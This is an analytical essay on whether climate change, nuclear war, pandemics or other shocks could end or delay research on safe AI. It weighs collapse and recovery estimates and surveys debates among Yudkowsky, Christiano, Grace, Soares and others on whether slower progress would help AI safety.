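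The survey covered wars within countries, but a collapse that ended advanced research everywhere would probably require a war between major powers. From here the argument is conjecture. In one common scenario, heat and water shortages drive India and Pakistan into a war over shared rivers, which then becomes a nuclear exchange. In April 2025 India suspended the treaty that divides the Indus rivers, and the two countries fought for four days the next month. But a terrorist attack set off that crisis. It shows that nuclear states can use water as a weapon against each other, but it is much weaker evidence that warming would start a war between them.

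Nobody has a tested model of the final step, from war and hardship to a lasting loss of institutions. Archaeologists have linked droughts to the fall of several early states, but those societies could not import grain from another continent. Modern societies can, although they depend on ships, banks and power grids to do so.

A long chain of uncertain steps is a reason to doubt any precise estimate of the probability of collapse, whether high or low. If a severe food crisis had a 10% chance, a major war had a 10% chance of following, and that war had a 10% chance of ending in global collapse, multiplying these would give this route a probability of one in a thousand. But one step can make another much more likely, and governments can turn a small shortage into a large one. In 2007 and 2008, several countries restricted rice exports to protect their own people, and the world price roughly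 tripled without any global harvest failure. Governments can also ease a shortage by releasing reserves.

### *Climate Endgame* and Halstead's reply to the pessimists

Beard and colleagues (2021) argued in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* that researchers had studied each kind of damage separately when they should have studied how the damage spreads. A failing ecosystem can reduce food production, food shortages can weaken governments, and weak governments can then fail to protect the ecosystem. They called the extreme case of this cycle a "global systems death spiral". They described how it could happen but did not claim to know its probability.

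*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that scientists had badly neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including worldwide collapse and eventual extinction, and had written too little about warming of 3°C or more given how likely it was. It proposed a research programme on how climate change could cause mass death through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease. By 2070, in a scenario with fairly high emissions and rapid population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. Only about 30 million do today, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. The affected areas would include two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens.

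The two billion are people who would live in that heat if they stayed where they are, not predicted deaths or migrants. Burgess, Ritchie and Pielke replied in the same journal that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated, and objected to the weight that climate research gives to implausibly high emissions. They had a point, since emissions are now growing more slowly than the high-emissions scenarios assumed. Kemp and colleagues could answer that the climate may respond more strongly to a given amount of carbon than the central estimate suggests, and that a society may collapse at a lower temperature than anyone expects. The neglect of these possibilities is a good reason to study them, but it isn't evidence of how probable they are.

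Later work has not settled this. *Climate Change and the Threat to Civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, 2022) distinguished among local collapses, a "broken world" in which governments fail across much of the globe while some large cities keep going, and collapse everywhere. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust and colleagues, 2025), a report by British actuaries and climate scientists, warned that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090. It applied the methods insurers use for ruinous risks, which start from the worst plausible case. This approach is sensible for insurance, but it doesn't give the probability that the foreclosure argument depends on.

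The most detailed case for a small risk comes from John Halstead, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022). Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most when setting priorities. Halstead thought that falling prices for clean energy had made the most extreme warming much less likely. He expected crop yields and living standards to keep rising in most places, though more slowly than without warming, and pointed out that life had survived much hotter periods. He modeled the risk of extinction from the direct effects of warming and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000. His best guess for the risk of existential catastrophe from indirect effects, such as war, was also on the order of 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000.

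The direct estimate is fairly convincing because it relies only on physics, crops and the fact that some countries are cold. Bostrom's Venus scenario, runaway warming, looks close to impossible. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, thought that people probably could not trigger it with carbon dioxide even in principle. News reports sometimes use "runaway warming" much more loosely. Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026) uses it for warming that raises energy costs and insurance premiums. UNEP's concerns in that report include tipping points, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet or the failure of the Atlantic current that carries heat north. Ice sheets take centuries to melt. The current could fail faster and do great harm to farming, although the IPCC had medium confidence in 2021 that it would not collapse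 abruptly before 2100.

Halstead's indirect estimate is less reliable because it depends on the steps of the chain that nobody can model. It also covers only existential catastrophe, so it excludes a collapse that stopped advanced research for eighty years and then ended, even though that would end every research programme now under way. Someone could accept all of Halstead's figures and still think such a collapse fairly likely.

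### Climate change as a risk factor

A danger can matter a great deal without ending civilisation itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord separated existential risks from existential "risk factors", which raise the probability of other disasters. Smoking is a risk factor for death in this sense: it does its damage through cancer and heart disease. His main example was war between great powers, which could lead to nuclear attack, engineered plagues or reckless weapons programmes. Ord proposed measuring a factor by how much the total risk would fall if the factor dropped from its present level to its lowest possible level:

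contribution of factor *f* = Pr(catastrophe | *f* at its present level) − Pr(catastrophe | *f* at its minimum)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a major nuclear war before superintelligence arrives is 5% without further warming and 5.5% with it, and that one in five such wars would permanently end research. Warming then adds 0.1 percentage points to *q*, the chance of a permanent end to research in the two-factor model. If AI has a 50% chance of turning out safe, this lowers the chance of a good outcome by only 0.05 percentage points.

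Climate change could also lower *s*, the chance that AI turns out safe if research survives. Governments quarrelling over flood damage and refugees may be less willing to sign other treaties, including treaties on AI. If that lowered *s* from 50% to 49%, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 0.98 points, about twenty times as much as in the war example. Nobody knows whether warming would have an effect of that size. But if climate change threatens safe AI within the next few decades, it seems more likely to do so by damaging political cooperation than by destroying laboratories, so a person can take the threat seriously without expecting a collapse.

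The argument that climate change should take priority because it makes governments worse at handling dangers is too broad. Corruption, inflation and bad schools also do this, so they could be given priority for the same reason. People who want to put climate change first have to show that its effect on governments is large and that extra work would reduce it. Rich and poor countries already argue over who should pay for climate damage, which is some evidence of strain, but there is no estimate of how much settling that argument would improve cooperation on AI.

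### Nuclear war and pandemics

Nuclear war could cause social collapse on its own, and much faster than climate change could. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. In *Nature Food*, Xia and colleagues (2022) combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the famine that would follow nuclear wars of six different sizes. In the smallest, between India and Pakistan, the world's calorie production fell in the models by about 7% within five years. A larger war between the two countries could kill more than two billion people, mostly far from the fighting. In a full war between the United States and Russia, calorie production fell by about 90% after three to four years, and more than five billion people could starve.

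*Adapting Agriculture to Climate Catastrophes* (Shi et al., 2025), a newer study that modelled only maize, found similar losses of 7% after a small nuclear war and 80% after the largest. Extra ultraviolet light from ozone damage could raise the larger loss to 87%. Switching to cold-tolerant varieties would reduce the losses slightly.

Both studies take the amount of soot as given, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires from a regional war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause lasting cooling, though other groups disputed their assumptions about how much fuel a city contains. Xia and colleagues also assume in their death toll estimates that international food trade stops. Even if the cooling were much milder, a large nuclear war would still destroy many of the cities where research takes place. It can also happen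 within a day, so it threatens AI research even on the shortest timelines, over which climate change poses little threat.

Pandemics can kill millions of people without causing social collapse. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and AI research continued throughout. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet many of its universities survived and rulers founded new ones in the following decades. Past epidemics are a poor guide to engineered diseases, which might be far worse because their makers could combine a high death rate with easy spread, and natural diseases rarely have both.

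### A collapse forecast that can be scored

In 2010, khafra forecast an energy gap between 2015 and 2060. Most predictions of collapse are too vague or too distant to check, but this one was easier to check because it gave dates. khafra held that the world no longer produced enough oil to both grow its economy and replace its energy system. Wind, solar and other renewables supplied roughly 0.3% of the world's power, and they would not replace existing capacity until late in the century, even with sustained exponential growth. Until then, people would have to build renewable plants with a shrinking supply of energy. khafra expected the poor to strip the equipment for scrap metal faster than others could build it.

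The International Energy Agency shared some of these worries. In 2008 it studied 800 oilfields and found that their output was falling by an average of 6.7% a year, a rate it expected to reach 8.6% by 2030. Even if demand stayed flat, the world would need 45 million barrels a day of new capacity by 2030, about four times what Saudi Arabia could produce. The agency's director declared that "the era of cheap oil is over". But the agency also expected producers to find the oil, and forecast that demand would grow from 85 million barrels a day to 106 million by 2030.

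The agency was much closer. The world used about 104 million barrels a day in 2025, helped by American shale drilling, which few people in 2010 expected to grow so large. Total energy supply has risen by more than a tenth since 2015, when khafra expected the gap to open. According to the research group Ember, wind and solar produced about 15% of the world's electricity in 2024. Their share in 2010 was already nearer 2% than the 0.3% used in the forecast. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean sources met all the growth in electricity demand in 2025. The forecast period runs until 2060, and the recent closure of the Strait of Hormuz showed that oil supplies can still fail suddenly. But khafra expected energy supply to shrink throughout the period, and it has grown for the first eleven years.

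khafra was right that energy is harder to replace than most goods, and went wrong about how people would respond to scarcity. High prices paid drillers to find more oil, while government support and mass production in factories made solar panels cheap. The last steps of the climate chain also depend on how people respond, so the failed forecast is a reason to be cautious about them. It is only a modest reason. A driller who relieves an oil shortage gets rich, but nobody earns much by keeping the whole planet cool, and the market is less likely to deal with warming unprompted. Plentiful oil even makes that problem worse: emissions from fossil fuels rose again in 2025, by between 0.4% and 1.1%, according to Carbon Brief.

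## Whether a collapse would end research on safe AI

khafra's energy shortage never came, but suppose that some other catastrophe does come before anyone builds superintelligence. According to the second premise of the foreclosure argument, it would destroy the capacity for advanced research. People who make the argument rarely say for how long. Laboratories might close for ten years and then reopen. Civilisation might fall apart and take centuries or millennia to rebuild. Or people might never regain advanced technology, and only then would research on safe AI be over for good.

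In the two-factor model, if other catastrophes again carry a steady risk of one in a thousand per year and AI has a 50% chance of turning out safe, a ten-year setback means ten more years of that risk. This adds about one percentage point to *q* and lowers the chance of a good outcome by about half a point. A permanent loss of technology lowers it by the whole 50 points, so it is roughly a hundred times as bad.

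A collapse followed by recovery is harder to classify. Everyone now working on AI would be long dead before anyone could build a computer again, but their descendants would get a second attempt. The collapse would therefore be a total loss to someone who cares about the present research programme, but might be a very small one to someone who cares about humanity's whole future.

### The 2011 estimate for nuclear war

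The LessWrong participant who guessed in 2011 that nuclear war lowers the chance of a good outcome from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points did not expect a war to kill everyone. The fear was that it might cripple civilisation too badly for anyone ever to build safe AI, or leave an unstable society that took fewer precautions with dangerous technology. Another participant asked what the percentages measured. The answer was the gap between the chance of a good outcome in a world that avoids nuclear war and the chance in our world, where a war may or may not happen. The questioner then split that gap into three probabilities:

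gap = *w* × *m* × *g*

Here *w* is the chance of a nuclear war, *m* is the chance that such a war prevents a good outcome that would otherwise have happened, and *g* is the chance of a good outcome without a war. With *w* = 1/5 and *g* = 1/4, the gap is *m*/20. A gap of 0.1 percentage points therefore means *m* is 2%, and a gap of one percentage point means *m* is 20%. The questioner found 2% plausible and thought 20% might be too.

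| Assumption | *w* | *m* | *g* | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2011 | 20% | 2–20% | 25% | 0.1–1 |
| War is less likely | 5% | 2–20% | 25% | 0.025–0.25 |
| AI is likelier to go well | 20% | 2–20% | 50% | 0.2–2 |
| AI will probably go badly | 20% | 2–20% | 5% | 0.02–0.2 |
| War rarely does permanent harm | 20% | 0.2% | 25% | 0.01 |

As in the two-factor model, a pessimist about AI has less to gain from preventing a catastrophe. But most of the uncertainty is in *m*. Sensible people might put the chance of nuclear war anywhere from 5% to 40%, a factor of eight, while *m* could be anywhere from a fraction of a per cent to a third.

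The questioner also doubted that the effect was negative. Survivors would have more time to think about dangerous technologies before anyone could build them again. Countries that had stayed out of the war would hold more power, and might use it more carefully. The first participant accepted this but calculated that if harm is twice as likely as a benefit of the same size, the expected effect is 2/3 − 1/3, or a third of the original estimate. The gap shrinks from 0.1–1 points to about 0.03–0.33 points, roughly the same order of magnitude.

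That reply depends on the harm and the benefit being equally large. If harm is twice as likely as benefit, but the benefit would be twice as large, the expected effect is zero. The questioner suspected that people wouldn't judge this fairly, because anyone horrified by nuclear war will want to believe that preventing it also helps with everything else, and others will overcorrect for that wish. A particular policy might also prevent only an unusual kind of war, with unusual effects on AI.

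One person in the thread suspected that a nuclear war would reduce existential risk overall, but added that trying to start one was not a winning strategy. Another objected that survivors might never rebuild, because earlier generations had already burned the coal and oil that were easiest to extract. This commenter would say only that recovery was more likely than not.

### How long recovery might take

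Luisa Rodriguez later made a much more detailed and much more optimistic estimate. She drafted it in 2019 and 2020 and posted it over two years later, with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She considered survivors who had lost industry and farming and lived by hunting and gathering. She expected farming to return within years if the climate allowed, because people in several regions had invented it independently after the last ice age. The return of industry is harder to predict because the industrial revolution happened only once. Her best guess was that if history ran again, a farming society would take about 10,000 years to industrialise.

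Rodriguez then adjusted this figure for what survivors would inherit. Leftover machines and materials would speed recovery, while used-up resources would slow it, and together these might multiply its speed by 0.5 to 1.5. Surviving knowledge might multiply it by 1.1 to 2, faster population growth by 1.1 to 3, and surviving institutions and values by 5 to 10. A backlash against technology might reduce it slightly, by a factor of 0.9 at worst. Multiplying the low figures gives about 3 and the high ones 90, so recovery would take between 100 and 3,700 years. A more pessimistic starting point of 90,000 years gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

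To turn these times into a probability, Rodriguez used an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity. Over 3,700 years, that adds up to a risk of about 0.4%. She then put the odds of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. She also tried a much higher limit of one in 14,000 per year, which lowered the odds to between 32% and 93% in the pessimistic case.

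The factor for institutions and values has the largest effect on the timing, and Rodriguez called it very speculative. Without it, the main estimate becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. At a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 per year, the total risk over even 18,000 years is only about 2%, so the estimated odds of recovery barely change. They stay high because the calculation assumes that survivors will eventually industrialise unless a natural disaster kills them first. It doesn't allow for a society that survives but never industrialises. It also leaves out deaths in the first decades after the collapse, which Rodriguez covered in a companion post.

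By the time she posted the draft, Rodriguez thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when writing it, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Even if warming did not cause a collapse, it could make one caused by nuclear war or a pandemic permanent. This supports the foreclosure argument better than the chain of events from heat to failed states does. However, the warming would have to be extreme, and current projections make that less likely than it seemed in 2010.

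Two other researchers have estimated how long recovery would take. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumed that humanity would need about a hundred survivors living close together. He expected their descendants to regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years once they could farm and share innovations as early farmers did. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, added up typical times for three stages: 2,000 years from hunting and gathering to established farming, 2,500 years to a complex pre-industrial state, and 500 years to industry.

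| Estimate | Starting point | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | About 100 hunter-gatherers | Within 20,000 years |
| Rodriguez, main guess | Hunter-gatherers with surviving books and tools | 100–3,700 years |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic guess | The same | 1,000–33,000 years |
| Jehn | Hunter-gatherers in a favourable climate | About 5,000 years (3,400–8,500) |

All of these start from an extremely bad collapse. If farming and towns survived, only Jehn's last stage would remain, which would take about 500 years. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in fifty years, but it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialised. After a global collapse, there might be no such countries.

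Jehn was also less confident than Rodriguez about the result. He thought people would probably return to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years, but called anything beyond that quite uncertain. MacAskill, in the chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future*, put the chance of recovery at roughly 95%, or 90% if survivors had no coal. Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher, wrote "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*. Commenting on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on MacAskill's chapter, Belfield summarized the conclusion that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be unrecoverable.

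Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Rodriguez drew heavily on conversations with Belfield and thanked MacAskill for guidance, and MacAskill cites Belfield in his notes. All three also rely on Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on how to rebuild technology from scratch. They nearly form a single school of thought, and nobody outside it has published an equally detailed case for the opposite view.

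These estimates can replace some of the guesswork in the 2011 formula. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five nuclear wars would cause a global collapse. If 3% of those collapses were permanent, which matches the low end of Rodriguez's 97% to 99.99% range for recovery, *m* would be 0.6% and the gap would be 0.03 points. If 40% were permanent, roughly in line with the LessWrong commenter who thought recovery only more likely than not, *m* would be 8% and the gap would be 0.4 points. Both calculations leave out the harm a war could do by making the survivors careless.

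A single recovery may not be enough either. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, a forum post, criticises writers on collapse for rarely defining recovery. It proposes that a civilisation has recovered once it regains the technology to destroy itself again. Suppose that each collapse has a 5% chance of being permanent, and that each recovered civilisation has a 50% chance of collapsing again before it builds superintelligence. The total chance of a permanent collapse is then 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.5), or about 9.5%, nearly double the risk from one collapse. It would be higher if each civilisation left fewer resources for the next. Rodriguez thought there were enough resources for one recovery or perhaps a few, but was much less sure about many.

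### What past collapses can show

Some historical cases support optimism about recovery. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gives Hiroshima's population in 1955 as 357,000, more than any of his estimates for the city before the atomic bomb. He also cites evidence that European wages more than doubled in the century after the Black Death, because the survivors had more land each. But Rome, which had about a million people at its peak under the emperors, did not have that many again until the twentieth century.

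Every collapse that historians have studied was regional. Hiroshima recovered with the help of a country that still had farms, railways and a government. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half lasted almost another thousand years, and scholars there and in the Islamic world preserved much of the old learning. These cases show that a devastated place can recover when other places are still working, but they are little evidence of what would happen if no such places remained. The lack of a permanent global collapse in the historical record is not very reassuring either, because no historians would have been left to record one.

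Records from further back have the same limitation. Jehn cites a study that used radiocarbon dates to trace human populations over 30,000 years. Recovery from most declines took 100 to 500 years, and the longest recovery took about 2,000. Societies that had declined more often tended to recover faster. Modern industrial society has experienced very few declines, so it might recover more slowly than average.

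A population can also be dangerously small for one society and normal for another. About 80 million people lived on Earth in 2500 BC, and their societies were growing. MacAskill admits that this does not show that 80 million survivors today would be safe. He compares population size to body weight, noting that he was healthy at twenty kilograms when he was six but would die if he weighed that now. Most people in 2500 BC knew how to grow or catch their own food, while most people in rich countries today do not.

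Books would be a great advantage to modern survivors. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counted about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions, where paper lasts well, and that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Survivors who read that germs cause disease would save a great many lives without having to rediscover it. But having an example to copy is not always enough. Builders mostly lost the art of making concrete after the fall of Rome and did not recover it until 1824, although the Pantheon was standing the whole time. Much of the skill in making computer chips would also be hard to recover, because engineers learn it on the job and a library would not preserve it.

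### Coal and oil

The LessWrong commenter who worried about fossil fuels was right that the easiest deposits are gone. In 1859 Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania only about 21 metres down. Drillers now get much of their new oil from beneath the deep sea or from shale that they have to fracture, and survivors could reach neither source without modern machines.

A collapse would leave plenty of fossil fuel in the ground. Halstead, in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, puts the recoverable fossil fuels at between 1 and 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, and people have burned only about half a trillion tonnes so far. But that estimate counts what today's industry could recover, and survivors might not be able to reach all of it. Rodriguez gave a better example in the North Antelope Rochelle mine, a surface mine in the United States that produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018. That is twice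 what all of Great Britain produced in 1850, a century into the industrial revolution. Survivors would not need deep shafts there, but they would have to clear away the rock above the coal, which the mine now does with enormous machines, and then carry the coal a long way to wherever people lived. Early industry would need far less than 100 million tons, so they could do this slowly.

Charcoal could replace some of the coal. It burns hotter than coal, and people can keep making it as long as they keep growing trees. But it takes a lot of land and labour, which is why British industry preferred coal. Dartnell thought that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult". A reader of Jehn's article was more pessimistic, arguing that coal made the British industrial revolution possible and that no society would get that far again without cheap fossil energy.

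Hanson took the opposite view, that the resources already used up "would probably matter little", because growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. That may be true of countries that can trade, such as Japan, which became rich with very little coal or oil of its own. The argument is weaker for survivors who have nobody to trade with, though they could still get metal by melting down scrap from abandoned cities.

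MacAskill's two figures fairly reflect how much coal matters to someone who takes the problem seriously without despairing. Lowering the chance of recovery from 95% to 90% doubles the risk of a permanent loss. A member of an effective altruism forum used a similar figure to assess a proposal to leave coal in the ground for survivors. The member guessed a 2% risk of civilisational collapse, mostly in futures where advanced AI is still very far off, and a 5% chance that industry would never recover from such a collapse. That makes the risk of a permanent loss 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. If AI has an even chance of turning out safe, removing this risk completely would raise the chance of a good outcome in the two-factor model by 0.05 percentage points.

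Closing coal plants would therefore have a small side benefit for recovery. It would limit the warming that could make farming difficult for survivors, and it would leave them more coal.

### Whether a smaller shock could stop AI research

AI research could stop long before civilisation collapsed, because it depends on a few suppliers that nobody could quickly replace. Kokotajlo noted in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020) that all the hardware relevant to AI research came from a handful of locations. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on them. The chips run in data centres that need as much electricity as a city.

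Hanson's general account of collapse explains why this is dangerous. Specialisation makes a society more productive, but it also lets a long failure of one system, such as electricity or transport, bring down the others. He defined a social collapse as a fall in productivity out of proportion to the disruption that caused it. A war over Taiwan might cause such a collapse in the AI industry while the rest of the world economy suffered a deep but ordinary recession.

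The chip industry has absorbed smaller shocks fairly well. Before Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine supplied about half of the purified neon that chipmakers use in their lasers. When its two main producers stopped work, chipmakers carried on with stored gas and other suppliers. A freeze in Texas in 2021 shut Samsung's chip factory in Austin for weeks. Losing Taiwan would be a far larger shock. New factories take several years to build and would need trained engineers, many of whom live in Taiwan.

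Even then, research would slow down but not stop. The chips already in data centres would keep working. If a tenth of them failed every year and nobody could replace them, 59% would still be running after five years. Researchers could use them for smaller experiments or look for ways to use each one more efficiently. A long power failure would be worse, since a data centre is useless without electricity. Kokotajlo lists an exceptionally severe solar storm that knocks out the world's electrical grid as one possible cause. Replacing large transformers can take a year or more, and governments would probably give AI laboratories a lower priority than hospitals and water pumps.

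The leading teams also have many of their researchers in or near San Francisco and London. An earthquake in California could kill some of them and close their offices for months. But most researchers can work from anywhere, and companies keep copies of their models in several places. A catastrophe might even increase spending on AI if governments thought AI could help them cope. Kokotajlo wrote that a global catastrophe might slow research, but could conceivably draw more attention to projects that help deal with the catastrophe.

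Like a full collapse, almost any of these shocks would delay unsafe AI too. Safety researchers mostly study the newest models, so they need the same chips and data centres as the people making those models more capable, and many work for the same companies. If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, both groups would lose years of work. Whether the setback made a good outcome more or less likely would depend on whether it slowed safety research more than work on capabilities.

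Even without a collapse, a shock can disrupt safety research and leave the rest of AI development unaffected. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and the staff of its charitable fund, a large funder of AI safety research, resigned. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month.

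## Whether slower technological progress would help or harm AI safety

A shock that set back unsafe AI by ten years and safety research by only two might help AI safety, although under the foreclosure argument any loss of research capacity is bad for safe AI. People who worry about AI have debated since at least 2013 whether a slowdown could help in this way, but mostly in connection with slow economic growth, which is much milder than a collapse.

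### Yudkowsky's case for slow growth

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, expected the future to depend on a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI, and he thought economic growth helped unfriendly AI. He said that in a world without dangerous AI, he would still consider growth one of the best things that can happen to people.

Yudkowsky reasoned that people can cobble together an unfriendly AI from many pieces, so many of them can work on it at once, and faster computers make up for gaps in their understanding. Friendly AI depends more on mathematical insights that build on each other, so extra people help little. A richer world would have more researchers and computers for both projects, but the builders of unfriendly AI would benefit more. Yudkowsky said he would prefer a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was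 due in 2035. He also felt inhibited about publishing his ideas for raising growth, such as a network of robotic electric cars.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often commented on LessWrong, made a version of this argument that does not depend on serial work. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and that people currently do 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 36. In either case, safety researchers have completed only 100 of their 2,000 units by then. Growth doesn't change how far they get, but it removes about 64 years in which something else could have changed the odds.

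Yudkowsky added that the movement concerned with these risks was growing faster than the economy, so each extra calendar year was worth a lot. The commenter owencb thought this was the best single argument that economic growth might be harmful, but pointed out that a movement's growth probably depends partly on the economy.

### A race in numbers

Slower AI progress could allow safety theory to be finished before superintelligence arrives, unless whatever slows AI also delays safety work too much. As a simplified example, suppose that building superintelligence takes 600 worker-years, which any number of people can share, and that safety theory takes 30 calendar years however many people work on it. With 30 AI workers, superintelligence arrives in year 20, ten years before the theory. With 15, it arrives in year 40, ten years after the theory. But if the disruption that halved the number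 of AI workers also halts safety work for 15 years, the theory arrives in year 45, five years after superintelligence.

| Case | AI arrives | Theory ready | Theory is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 AI workers | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years late |
| 15 AI workers | Year 40 | Year 30 | 10 years early |
| 15 AI workers, safety work halted for 15 years | Year 40 | Year 45 | 5 years late |
| 30 AI workers, all work halted for 15 years | Year 35 | Year 45 | 10 years late |
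| 30 AI workers, everyone at half speed | Year 40 | Year 60 | 20 years late |

A slowdown helps in this example only if it slows AI development much more than safety research. A catastrophe that stops both for 15 years leaves safety theory as far behind as before, and one that halves the speed of both doubles the gap. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives no general reason to welcome lost research capacity.

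### Grace's and Christiano's replies

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thought economic growth had the opposite effect to the one Yudkowsky claimed. Grace (2013) pointed out in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth without much population growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. Robotic cars and better coffee lids, for example, give a mathematician more hours to think. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done side by side, as serial work requires.

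Grace's point is right, but the effect may be small. If growth makes everyone in the toy case 10% more productive, superintelligence arrives in year 18.2 and the theory in year 27.3. The gap shrinks from 10 years to 9.1, and the order stays the same. Growth would have to speed up thinking itself by a lot to reverse the order. Much of the money behind recent AI has gone into chips and data centres, which help builders more directly than they help theorists.

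Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, made a broader objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Yudkowsky's conclusion needed five claims to be true:

1. The future depends mainly on whether people build Friendly or unfriendly AI.
2. They will build it soon, and the relevant work has started.
3. The result depends mainly on a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
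4. That theory is hard mainly because the work is serial.
5. Slightly more growth this year makes AI work noticeably more parallel.

Christiano would not put any of these above 50%, and he put the chance that all five were true at less than 1%. He thought that even if they were all true, the harm from growth would be tiny compared with its effect on the risk of war.

Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. He dismissed the second claim as irrelevant, treated the third and fourth as a single claim with odds of 2:1 to 4:1, and gave the first claim odds of at least 5:1 and the last at least 10:1. Multiplied together, his odds come to between about 50% and 66%. The two men's estimates for the same list differed by a factor of more than fifty, so the arithmetic did little to settle their disagreement.

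Christiano argued that growth is beneficial because it speeds up some things more than others, whereas speeding up everything equally would change nothing. Growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including education, science and government. It has less effect on wars and accidents, and almost none on ageing or natural disasters. A faster-growing world should therefore go through fewer wars before it develops any given technology. Yudkowsky asked how this would help with AI in particular, and Christiano replied that people under pressure from a war or a threatened collapse would more often choose to run a less safe machine.

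Christiano also thought that a million extra knowledge workers, present for a single year, would not make AI work more parallel unless much of the relevant work was already under way, which seemed unlikely in 2013. Unlike his point about war, that objection is much weaker now, because a million extra workers could do a great deal for AI companies.

By the end of the discussion, Yudkowsky said it had made both him and Dai question a conclusion that had seemed obvious to them. Christiano did not become enthusiastic about growth either. In *On progress and prosperity* (2014), he argued that material progress must eventually reach its limits, so speeding it up mostly brings forward wealth that humanity would have reached anyway and does little to determine what kind of future follows.

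### Soares on serial and parallel work

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used the same distinction in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) to argue against safety researchers whose work also made AI more capable. They often defended this work by saying that it advanced safety more than capabilities. Soares replied that the two kinds of progress do not trade off so simply.

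In his illustration, making AI safe takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, which hiring more people can't shorten. If superintelligence is 26 years away, a team can finish with a year to spare. But if a project completes all 900 parallel person-years at once and brings superintelligence two years closer, the team will finish a year late.

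Soares cited observing how current models behave as an example of fairly parallel work, because thousands of people can do it at once. His example of serial work was finding the right concepts for thinking about minds, which may take successive generations of researchers, each trained in a slightly better framework than the last.

One commenter objected that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually hard to do in parallel, while engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime when governments hire more engineers. The reply was that engineers can divide up a problem only after someone has specified it, and that alignment had not reached that stage. Others thought safety might never need a complete theory, because if AI improves gradually, researchers could use each generation of reasonably safe machines to help make the next one safe.

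Automating safety research is now a central part of the dispute. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, saw automation as a way to do a very large amount of safety work quickly. If machines think much faster than people, they could complete even steps that must be done in order in less calendar time. Twenty extra years before such machines exist might then be worth less than two extra years afterward, provided that people can trust the results. Delaying the machines would be worth much more if safety research lacks concepts that people must find for themselves.

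### War, rivalry and haste

The effects of slow growth in a peaceful world are a poor guide to the effects of a catastrophe. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, Kawoomba, noted that research is such a small part of the economy that almost anything could outweigh the effect of overall growth on it. For instance, a cold war between China and the United States would slow growth but greatly speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research was small enough for this to happen.

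Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) that most catastrophes would leave survivors and make war among them more likely. War brings large public investment in new technology, a willingness to take risks to get it first, and hostility that makes agreements harder to reach. He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent. The Manhattan Project employed more than 130,000 people during the Second World War, India's programme followed its conflict with China, and Pakistan's followed its 1971 war with India.

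Tomasik also worried about how a disaster would affect people's values. Frightened and desperate people have less attention to spare for the suffering of others. Present society is unusually humane by historical standards, and after a large enough disaster, a less humane one might build advanced AI. He suspected that technology would return more reliably than democracy, because conflict forces states to improve their weapons but not to become free.

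He also took seriously the possibility that a setback would help. It might leave more time for reflection, and countries might learn to cooperate by facing a shared danger, with climate policy as practice for the harder problem of AI. But faster progress can also bring wisdom and better monitoring sooner, so he thought the overall effect of the extra time was very unclear. His aim was to reduce suffering rather than to maximise the chance of survival. In 2015 he withdrew his support for work against extinction risks other than AI for reasons specific to that aim, but the argument about war and haste doesn't depend on it.

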